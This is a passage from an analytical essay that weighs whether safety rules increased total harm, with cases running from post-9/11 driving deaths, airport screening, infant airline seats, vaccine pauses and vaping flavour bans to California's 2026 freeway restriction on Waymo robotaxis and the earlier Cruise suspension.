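Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan used a different baseline, projecting forward the trend between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001. They estimated that there were 1,018 more road deaths than expected over three months, an increase of 9%, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). The US would normally have had about 11,000 road deaths in those months, so lowering the baseline by about 6% is enough to raise Gigerenzer's estimate to Sivak and Flannagan's.

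In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) used a statistical model that allowed for time trends, weather and road conditions. They compared the results with deaths involving commercial vehicles, since lorry drivers were not switching from flying to driving. They estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported an early total of 1,200, and another version of the paper's abstract gives about 2,170.

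| Estimate | Period | Extra road deaths | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | October to December 2001 | 353 | Average of the same months, 1996–2000 |
| Gigerenzer, 2006 | October 2001 to September 2002 | 1,595 | The same average, adjusted for a slightly higher toll in early 2001 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October to December 2001 | 1,018 | Trend from January to August |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 | 327 a month | Statistical model with commercial vehicles as a control |
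| Blalock and colleagues | Whole period | Up to 2,300 | The same model |

The higher estimates are too large to be explained by people driving instead of flying. Americans travelled about 43 billion miles a month on domestic flights in 2000, so the falls that Gigerenzer reports amount to roughly 21 billion fewer passenger miles over three months. About 15 people died on US roads per billion vehicle miles at the time. If every missing passenger had driven the same distance alone, a little over 300 people would have died. But many people stayed at home or shared a car, and interstates are safer than other roads, so probably between 100 and 200 people died in those three months because they drove somewhere instead of flying there.

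Something else must account for the remaining deaths. Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase, while deaths on rural interstates were only 1% higher than expected. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share. Sivak suggested that many people who gave up a flight took family outings by car instead. Blalock and colleagues calculated that extra miles explained only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month in their estimate, so driving also became more dangerous per mile.

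Stress is one possible reason for this. Su, Tran and colleagues argued in 2009 that deaths had risen significantly only in the Northeast, where alcohol- and drug-related traffic citations also rose. If they are right, telling frightened travellers that planes are safer than cars would have saved few of the people who died, because they weren't choosing between flying and driving.

### Did the same people stop flying and start driving?

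Air travel fell and road deaths rose after September 11, but national totals can't show whether the people who died had switched from flying to driving or had never considered flying. A comment on Gigerenzer's first paper, with the same title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, describes this problem as a possible "ecological fallacy", the error of inferring what individuals did from figures for a whole population.

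Su and colleagues went further and questioned whether Americans drove more at all. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) explain in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that driving for a given month grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so the rise of about 2.9% in late 2001 looks ordinary. But growth had been only 0.9% earlier that year, when the economy was weak, and the long-run average is a poor guide to how much driving would otherwise have grown. One of Su and colleagues' statistical tests also had only nine data points and about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

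Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In late 2001, monthly driving per person rose by 27.2 miles from a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of 9.9 miles for that season. Driving rose more in states closer to New York, but the length of major highway per inhabitant was a better predictor of the rise. Traffic deaths rose most where driving rose most, and the increase in deaths was not clearly related to distance from New York.

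This is a good answer to Su and colleagues and a partial answer to the comment. People in Montana had less reason than New Yorkers to be stressed by the attacks but more opportunity to drive, so a pattern that matches the highway network suggests that people drove instead of flying. But the analysis uses state-level data, so it cannot identify individuals who changed their plans. The correlation between extra driving and extra deaths was moderate, at 0.42.

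Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, compared driving deaths and injuries in the 20 days after the attacks with those on the same days in 2000 and 2002. The death rate hardly changed, although there were more minor injuries than in 2000. Twenty days may be too short to detect a rise of a few per cent.

Road deaths rose by at least several hundred, partly because people were afraid to fly. The commonly repeated figure of about 1,500 is an estimate of all the extra road deaths in a year, so it overstates how many people died because they drove instead of flying.

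### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004 bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spaniards travelled less by train for two months, but highway traffic and road deaths also fell. Antonio López-Rousseau's *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* proposed that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less alarmed by a single attack, and that Spain had less of a car culture. Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people, compared with 808 in the United States. Public transport was also good enough to bring passengers back quickly.

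London's result was in between. After bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people on 7 July 2005, Ayton and colleagues used trends from earlier years to estimate what travel would have been without the attacks. Over the following nine months, underground journeys were 7.1% below the prediction and cycling on main roads was 10.6% above it. Cyclist casualties in the second half of the year were 214 (15.4%) above the prediction, while car casualties did not increase. Central London had a congestion charge and little parking, so few commuters could switch to a car.

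Cycling killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the underground, so switching to it was dangerous. But most of the 214 casualties would have been injuries, not deaths, and the exercise from cycling could offset some of the harm. The three cities' experience (counting New York as the American case) suggests that fear alone is a poor predictor of the share of trips diverted to other transport.

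### Airport screening

The attacks also led to a rule that made flying less convenient even for people who weren't afraid. Congress required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, up from about 5% before the attacks.

Airports introduced baggage screening at different times, while fear affected the whole country in the same months. This allowed Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, to separate the effect of screening from that of fear. They compared passenger numbers at airports that had started screening with numbers at airports that had not. They also checked passengers who were changing planes, who took the same flights from the same airports but had been through security elsewhere. A local problem such as a strike should have affected these passengers as well.

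Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, the number fell by about 16%, which fits the idea that people drove instead where that was practical. The number of connecting passengers did not fall. Replacing private staff at passenger checkpoints with federal employees had little effect, so the extra time and trouble with bags probably mattered more than security in general.

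Blalock and colleagues estimated 129 road deaths by multiplying the 3.2 million trips they thought screening had prevented in the last quarter of 2002 by 2.7 boardings per trip and 15 deaths per million lost boardings. They took the death rate from their own work on the months after the attacks, when stress unrelated to security queues may have made roads more dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that screening was in place nationwide throughout the quarter, but 33 of the 50 busiest airports began it only at the very end. Even for a quarter with screening everywhere, 129 deaths looks too high. The median trip in the data was about 1,200 miles each way, so 3.2 million return trips total nearly 8 billion miles. If every one of those travellers had driven alone, about 120 people would have died, and many would have stayed at home instead of driving.

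The figure has nevertheless continued to circulate. Schneier, in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes a book by John Mueller and Mark Stewart that attributes 500 road deaths a year to airport security and cites this study. That number presumably comes from multiplying the study's estimate of 129 deaths by four, which gives 516. But Blalock and colleagues wrote that they couldn't measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003 and expected it to fade as airports improved their equipment, so the annual figure has almost no support. The study's estimate of lost passengers is solid, but its estimate of deaths is rough.

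Screening may also have prevented bombings. In 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. If screening caused 100 extra road deaths a year, it would have to prevent one such attack about every three years to break even. If it caused 500, it would have to prevent nearly two a year. In 2002 a government could reasonably have believed that screening prevented attacks at the lower rate, but the higher rate would have been hard to defend.

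Airports could also screen bags without most of the inconvenience. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that scanned bags out of sight after passengers handed them over at the ticket counter, which added no time to the journey. Installing these machines everywhere before enforcing the rule would have sent fewer passengers onto the roads, but it would also have left more bags unscreened in the meantime.

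### Child seats on aircraft

US regulators considered the same kind of diversion when deciding whether to require child seats on planes. American airlines let children under two travel free on a parent's lap. In a crash or severe turbulence a parent can't hold on to a baby, and a White House commission recommended in 1996 that the FAA require child seats. The agency declined in 2005. Shackelford's *FAA Decides Not to Mandate Use of Child Safety Seats on Aircraft* (2005) quotes the agency's administrator arguing that the cost of extra tickets would lead some families to drive instead.

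FAA staff reviewed 32 years of airline accidents for *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) and found three infants whom a child seat would have saved, the last in 1994. Because flying had become much safer since then, they expected a rule requiring child seats to save no more than one infant in the next 10 to 15 years.

The rule would have raised the cost of an average family's trip by 45%, since an infant flies with 2.2 other people on average and the family would have to buy 3.2 tickets instead of 2.2. The staff assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. Over ten years, 11.3 million of 80 million family trips, or 14%, would move to the road, adding 6.4 billion miles of driving. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 people would die.

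The death rate is a careful estimate in most respects. The staff lowered it because parents with children in the car drink less and drive more slowly. But they averaged rural and urban interstates by length of road, which pushed the rate up, because most traffic is on urban interstates, which are safer. Weighting by traffic would bring the total to about 50 deaths. Families on long trips use rural interstates more than most drivers, so the right figure is probably between that and the staff's total.

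The diversion share is the weakest number because the staff assumed it rather than measuring it. A critic interviewed by CBS News said that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and wants child seats to be compulsory, had found no correlation between air fares and highway deaths. That is a weak test, since about seven extra deaths a year would be too few to detect among more than 30,000 highway deaths.

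The FAA's conclusion would hold even if far fewer than 14% of families switched to driving. If 14% switching causes 72 deaths, 0.2% switching causes one. On these numbers, the rule would increase total harm if more than one family in 500 drove instead of buying the extra ticket. A 45% price rise would almost certainly lead more families than that to drive.

Paediatricians reached the same conclusion with a much higher threshold than the FAA's. *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents*, a 2003 news release from the University of California, San Francisco, gives their estimate that the rule would backfire if 5% to 10% of families drove instead of flying. The FAA's estimate of 14% is above that range, but a sceptic who thought the true share was 3% would side with the Safety Board.

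Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2025), a travel blog, describes renewed calls for a rule against carrying infants on laps after a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 with three lap infants on board. Nobody died, but vivid near misses like this often lead to new rules. The FAA still allows infants to fly on laps, and Kaufman (2026), in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, calls the decision one of his favourite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

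The cost could fall on someone other than the parents. Supporters of a rule have suggested that airlines give infants any empty seats for free. The FAA objected that planes were 83% full, and fuller on busy routes, so most families would still have to pay. But an airline that offered a free seat only when one was empty would protect some infants without causing any families to drive instead.

### Pausing a vaccine

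Regulators had years to do the calculation in the child seat case, but European governments had days in March 2021. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March after reports of unusual blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same on 15 March. Three days later, the European Medicines Agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries soon resumed using the vaccine.

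The vaccine did occasionally cause clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of the platelets that normally help blood to clot. British regulators had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths by the end of March, after about 20 million doses. In a 2021 *BMJ* study of about 281,000 people in Denmark and Norway who had received the vaccine, Anton Pottegård and colleagues found 2.5 more clots in the brain's veins per 100,000 people than in the general population, several times the early British rate.

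Age mattered because COVID-19 is much more dangerous to the old, while the clots were more common in the young. Statisticians at the Winton Centre in Cambridge compared the two risks for British regulators, assuming a fairly low level of infection. For every 100,000 people in their sixties, the vaccine would prevent 14.1 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clots. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots.

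These numbers support restricting the vaccine by age rather than suspending it for everyone. Delaying vaccination by a week would cause about 0.9 more intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, more than four times the number of clots they would avoid by never having the vaccine. The delay would cause more admissions at higher levels of infection, such as those in France and Italy that March. A pause prevents clots only if officials then change who gets the vaccine, as some did. France resumed vaccination for people aged 55 and over, and at the end of March Germany limited the vaccine to people over 60, two months after its advisers had recommended it only for people under 65.

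Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the 2021 pause in vaccination in France and Italy. They found that the extra COVID-19 deaths would far outnumber deaths from clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine, and that the gap would widen with a longer pause or faster spread of the virus. Nobody has measured these extra deaths, and for a pause of a few days they would be impossible to detect among the thousands of people who were dying.

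The same comparison of risks can favour stopping a vaccine. Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether in April, and Norway in May. Both had low infection rates and enough Pfizer and Moderna vaccine to cover most people after a modest delay. Norway's public health institute concluded that younger Norwegians were more likely to die from the AstraZeneca vaccine than from Covid-19.

The United States was in a similar position when it paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April. Six women had developed the same kind of clots after about 6.8 million doses. Johnson & Johnson had supplied fewer than 5% of American doses, so most people could get a different vaccine that did not cause these clots, much as most passengers booked on a grounded 737 MAX could take another plane. The pause also let officials warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition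 worse. Use of the vaccine resumed after ten days, with a warning. By then officials had found 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died.

The larger worry was that pauses would damage confidence in vaccines. In YouGov polls that March, 61% of French and 55% of German respondents called the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe. The share who considered it safe fell within about a month from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy, while opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed. After the American pause, the health policy organisation KFF found that 46% of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the other two. The US vaccination rate peaked in the week of the pause and then declined, but many of the people who most wanted a vaccine had already received one, so the pause may have contributed little to the decline.

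Pausing may also preserve trust in the authorities. In a 2021 study, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it reduced trust. These results may not carry over to a real scare, but Denmark's experience is at least consistent with them. The country stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine for good and explained its reasons, and by autumn 2021 more than 95% of Danes over 50 had had a COVID-19 vaccine.

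A fair comparison for the pause is a government that kept vaccinating and said little about the clots. If people had later learned that officials knew, they could have lost trust in every vaccine. Nobody can quantify that loss. But a pause of a few days, followed by an age limit, probably caused few deaths, and it is easier to defend than it looks from the formula's first-round numbers.

### Vaping injuries and flavour restrictions

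In the summer of 2019, young Americans began arriving in hospital with severe lung damage after vaping. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths. Among patients who told doctors what they had vaped, 82% reported products containing THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, and 14% reported only nicotine.

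The evidence soon pointed to vitamin E acetate, an oil that illicit dealers used to thicken cannabis liquid. In December 2019 Blount and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had found it in the lung fluid of 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. Some patients may have hidden their use of an illegal drug, so the true share of cases from nicotine alone was probably below 14%.

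Many of the rules targeted nicotine. Massachusetts stopped sales of every vaping product in September 2019, while Michigan, New York, Rhode Island, Washington and other states restricted flavoured nicotine vapes, though courts blocked some of the orders. In January 2020 federal regulators acted against most flavoured cartridges. They had a separate reason, since 27.5% of American high-school students were vaping. The injuries made it easier to pass rules that some officials already wanted, as Love Canal had done for the Superfund law.

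The scare also changed what people believed about vaping. Early CDC advice told people to consider avoiding all e-cigarettes. In a national survey, the share of American adults who thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than ordinary cigarettes rose from 6.8% in 2018 to 28.3% in 2020. Most toxicologists think cigarettes are more harmful, because burning tobacco produces far more carcinogens. People who believed otherwise had little reason to switch from smoking to vaping, and a reason to go back to cigarettes if they had already switched.

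Abigail Friedman, Michael Pesko and colleagues matched flavour restrictions in hundreds of American towns, counties and states to shop sales. They found that for every 0.7-millilitre vaping pod people didn't buy because of a restriction, they bought 12 to 15 more cigarettes, depending on the version of the paper. The maker of the best-selling pods compared one pod to a pack of 20 cigarettes. If that is about right, smoking replaced between 60% and 75% of the lost vaping.

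In a separate study of adults aged 18 to 29, Friedman, Pesko and a co-author found that state restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points. The increase in smoking was about 61% of the decrease in vaping, which is close to the estimate from sales, although the two studies share authors.

If b is zero, a restriction raises total harm when the diversion share exceeds h_R / h_A, which here is the harm of vaping relative to smoking. Britain's Royal College of Physicians judged in 2016 that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm of smoking. That estimate is controversial, and nobody has vaped for long enough to test it. Even if vaping were half as harmful as smoking, a restriction with a diversion share of 60% would still raise total harm.

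Critics reasonably object that shop scanners miss most specialist vape shops and online sellers, so uncounted vapes may have replaced some of the "lost" pods. The true ratio of cigarettes to vapes would then differ from the estimate, although this wouldn't explain why cigarette sales rose. The calculation also ignores teenagers who would never have smoked and whom a restriction may keep off nicotine. They may be few compared with adult smokers, but they would benefit for decades.

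An earlier study by Friedman found that the odds of smoking among San Francisco high-school students more than doubled, relative to other districts, after the city banned flavoured tobacco and vapes. But researchers pointed out that the city's students had answered the survey in late 2018, before officials began to enforce the ban. The later work on sales doesn't depend on that survey.

Restricting cigarettes at the same time may be a better policy than restricting vapes alone. In 2020 Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes as well as flavoured vapes, and cigarette sales in the state fell. But some of its smokers were buying in New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where sales rose, so the net fall was smaller than the fall in Massachusetts.

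### Ranking the evidence

The flavour restrictions provide the best evidence that a rule increased total harm. Researchers measured the shift to cigarettes in many places where restrictions began at different times, and the danger of smoking is among the best-established facts in medicine. The main uncertainty is about teenagers, but it matters less for the claim that a rule made in response to the lung injuries was a mistake, because the restricted products had caused few if any of those injuries.

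The child seat decision is the next strongest case, even though it assumes that higher fares would lead some families to drive instead of fly. The benefit of requiring child seats would have been so small that a very small shift to driving would have outweighed it. The case would be stronger if someone had measured how families respond to higher fares.

The road deaths after the attacks of 11 September rank third. Deaths did rise, and state figures link much of the rise to extra driving, but researchers disagree about how many people died and why. The rise is also evidence about the effects of fear rather than a rule. The airport screening case is weak evidence that the rule raised total harm. The fall in passenger numbers is the best-measured part of the aviation cases, but the death toll is a rough calculation and the benefit of screening is unknown.

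The vaccine suspensions rank last. The risks by age were well measured, and they make a long suspension for older people in a country with many infections look clearly harmful. But the actual pauses were short, the estimates of deaths come from models, and the pauses could have either raised or lowered trust. Economists measured deaths from the nuclear shutdowns directly but disagreed about their number, so those estimates belong near the road deaths in this ranking.

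## Restrictions on driverless cars after incidents

Several American states responded to the vaping injuries by restricting products that had caused few if any of the injuries. California's restriction on driverless cars in November 2026 was better targeted, since it covered the company and the type of road involved in the incidents. It may still have increased the number of people hurt, because the company's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. Whether it did depends mostly on how the cars perform on freeways, and nearly all the published evidence comes from city streets.

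### The freeway order

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such entries. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May and recalled nearly its whole fleet in June. For a software fault, a recall means reporting the defect to the federal road safety agency and updating the cars. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

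The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises recall documents that list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, when a Waymo tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down spread widely before the state announced its response.

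California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the news came out six days later. The order bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway but lets it continue on ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV added that this happened despite restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May.

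To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and the other situations they are supposed to handle. The DMV will then review the fixes and decide. Its statement set no deadline and no numerical standard for "safely".

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The order therefore affected passengers outside California, where the DMV has no authority, although Waymo might have stopped those rides anyway.

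On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and the company had finished that update before the order took effect. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have been in 3.77 per million miles. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer injury crashes. The estimated reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone is 95%, but that estimate is based on only about three such crashes involving Waymo's cars.

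Waymo's figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures come from police records and mileage data for passenger cars in the same cities. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since a mile downtown is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. They also raise the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be about 74%.

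The comparison includes Waymo crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes it a harder test for Waymo. But it includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, to match the rule used in police data. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and caused two cars behind it to collide with each other, the comparison would leave that crash out.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places. They read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own.

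Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The 35% figure includes crashes that hurt nobody, so it measures something different from the 90% figure, but a gap that large is still a reason to be careful with any single city's benchmark.

Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence because the injured person files the claim, not the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo helped write that study. It also wrote the peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million miles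 that Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, which found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), looks only at the mix of crash types, so it doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage figures, and its results are consistent with these findings.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. It would take a large error in the human benchmark to reverse this finding.

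### The 18% calculation

Suppose that the city average also holds on freeways, and that nothing is lost when a trip simply doesn't happen. By the ban formula, the order raises injuries if the share of affected miles that moves to human drivers is above 0.67 / 3.77, or about 18%. The same sum for each city gives a wide range:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Break-even diversion share |
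|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 13% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 16% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 35% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 18% |

Nobody has measured what share of freeway miles moved to human drivers after the order, but it is probably above 18%, the point at which the order would add as many injury crashes as it removed. Someone going from San Francisco to the airport will usually still go, most obviously with a human driver. If 60% of the miles moved, the city rates imply that the order removed 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and added 2.26, a net increase of about 1.6.

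The total would still be small. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If a quarter of those miles were on freeways (an assumed figure, since the company's safety page doesn't list freeway miles separately), the pause in all five areas would add about 1.5 injury crashes a week, or 20 over three months. Most of these would be minor.

### Why freeways may be different

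Both the human benchmark and the insurance institute's study exclude freeways. According to Collision Repair Mag, the institute left them out because Waymo was not operating on them during the study period. Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for only a few months before the May pause, so most of its 271 million miles provide little evidence of how its cars behave there.

In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. That category accounts for nearly half of the total reduction, but freeways have almost no intersections. Freeways also have few pedestrians and cyclists, and injury crashes involving them fell by 93% and 86%, respectively. Without these three categories, Waymo had 136 injury crashes, compared with an expected 427 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The break-even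 share would then be 32% instead of 18%.

For rear-end collisions, which are common in freeway traffic, the reduction was only 48%. Some of these may be cases where a human hit a Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent. If the freeway reduction were also 48%, the order would raise injuries only if more than about half of the miles moved to human drivers.

Freeways are also safer per mile than other roads for human drivers, but a crash at 65 miles an hour is more likely to be fatal. A count of injury crashes weighs a bruised shoulder and a death equally. This matters little in the city comparison, because Waymo does even better there on serious crashes than on minor ones. Nobody outside the company knows whether that is also true on freeways.

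Software changes also make the record harder to use. Roughly 60% of Waymo's miles date from before 2026, and the company has updated the cars many times since. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In the formula for updating an estimate after an accident, M is smaller than 271 million miles, and much smaller for freeways.

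The whole fleet also shares the closed-lane fault. On 5 November, three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. One update could correct the fault in every car at once, but Waymo's summer update did not.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in November after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Two failed fixes for different faults are reason to doubt Waymo's ability to check its own repairs, so a regulator is justified in asking for proof that the repairs work before the cars return, even if the crash statistics are correct.

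The danger is also concentrated on construction workers, who have only cones and signs between them and traffic on a closed freeway and gain nothing from a passenger's quicker ride to the airport. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the order is a risk transfer, since it protects workers and moves some risk to people in cars. Many people would accept a few extra minor crashes to protect the workers.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the workers' risk could matter. Suppose that human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million freeway miles, that Waymo's ordinary rate is a third of that, and that 60% of Waymo's freeway miles move to human drivers. Not counting crashes in closed lanes, the order then adds about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. If a quarter of Waymo's miles are on freeways, as guessed earlier, its cars entered closed lanes about twice per million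 freeway miles in October and early November. About one entry in four would have to injure somebody to offset the extra crashes.

None of the 11 entries in those weeks injured anyone. That is reassuring, but 11 is a small number. If the chance of injury were one in five, 11 harmless entries in a row would still happen about 9% of the time. A car that hits a worker at freeway speed will also probably kill them. If one such collision counts as much as ten ordinary injury crashes, a chance of about 3% per entry of hitting someone is enough for the order to prevent as much harm as it causes, and 11 harmless entries can't rule that out.

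Some of the affected trips also stay with Waymo, on slower roads. If 40% of the freeway miles became street miles in a Waymo, 40% moved to human drivers and 20% disappeared, the order would add about 1.1 injury crashes per million miles at the city rates. That is less than half of the 2.3 it would add if 80% moved to human drivers. The slower route has its own risks from junctions, pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo has a long record on those roads.

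My best guess from these numbers would be that a short restriction does little harm and could easily do some good.

A long freeway restriction is harder to defend than a short one, because extra crashes accumulate for as long as the cars stay off the freeways, while the danger to workers ends once Waymo's cars can recognise a closed lane. If most closures happen at night, a night-time restriction might have protected most of the workers with far fewer extra crashes, though it would not have helped during a midday traffic break.

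### The suspension of Cruise

California's previous restriction on a driverless taxi company was much broader. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

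Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they didn't mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find a plan to deceive them.

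On 24 October 2023 California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors, its parent company, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

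The missing information matters more to the calculation than the accident does. Regulators get most of their evidence about h_R from the company. If the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, they have to doubt its other reports too, and a good average becomes weak evidence of safety. Cruise had also driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so one serious accident should have changed an estimate of its safety a lot. Both reasons supported a full suspension. They are weaker for Waymo, which has driven some 50 times as many miles and which nobody has accused of hiding the freeway incidents.

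The direct effect on road injuries was probably too small to measure, because Cruise had only a few hundred driverless cars. Many of its passengers must have gone back to human drivers for a while, but Waymo was already operating in San Francisco and opened its service there to everyone in 2024.

By 2026 the DMV had more options. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter safety requirements for permits, more data reporting and broader enforcement tools. The freeway order stopped the part of Waymo's service where the failures had happened and let more than half a million weekly rides continue on city streets. If the DMV had suspended the whole service, as it did with Cruise, the 18% threshold would have applied to the roads where the evidence for it is good, and the order would almost certainly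 have increased injuries.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known argument against excessive caution in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled road deaths over several decades, comparing a policy that allowed driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Cars that are slightly safer than people save some lives immediately, and engineers can use the driving experience to improve them.

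Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark. That is just enough for the people in the survey described earlier, who wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. Reimer told Sataua that the cars would need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. A regulator who insisted on a tenfold reduction in injury crashes would have kept Waymo off the road. If people had driven 60% of Waymo's 271 million miles instead, there would have been about 430 more injury crashes.

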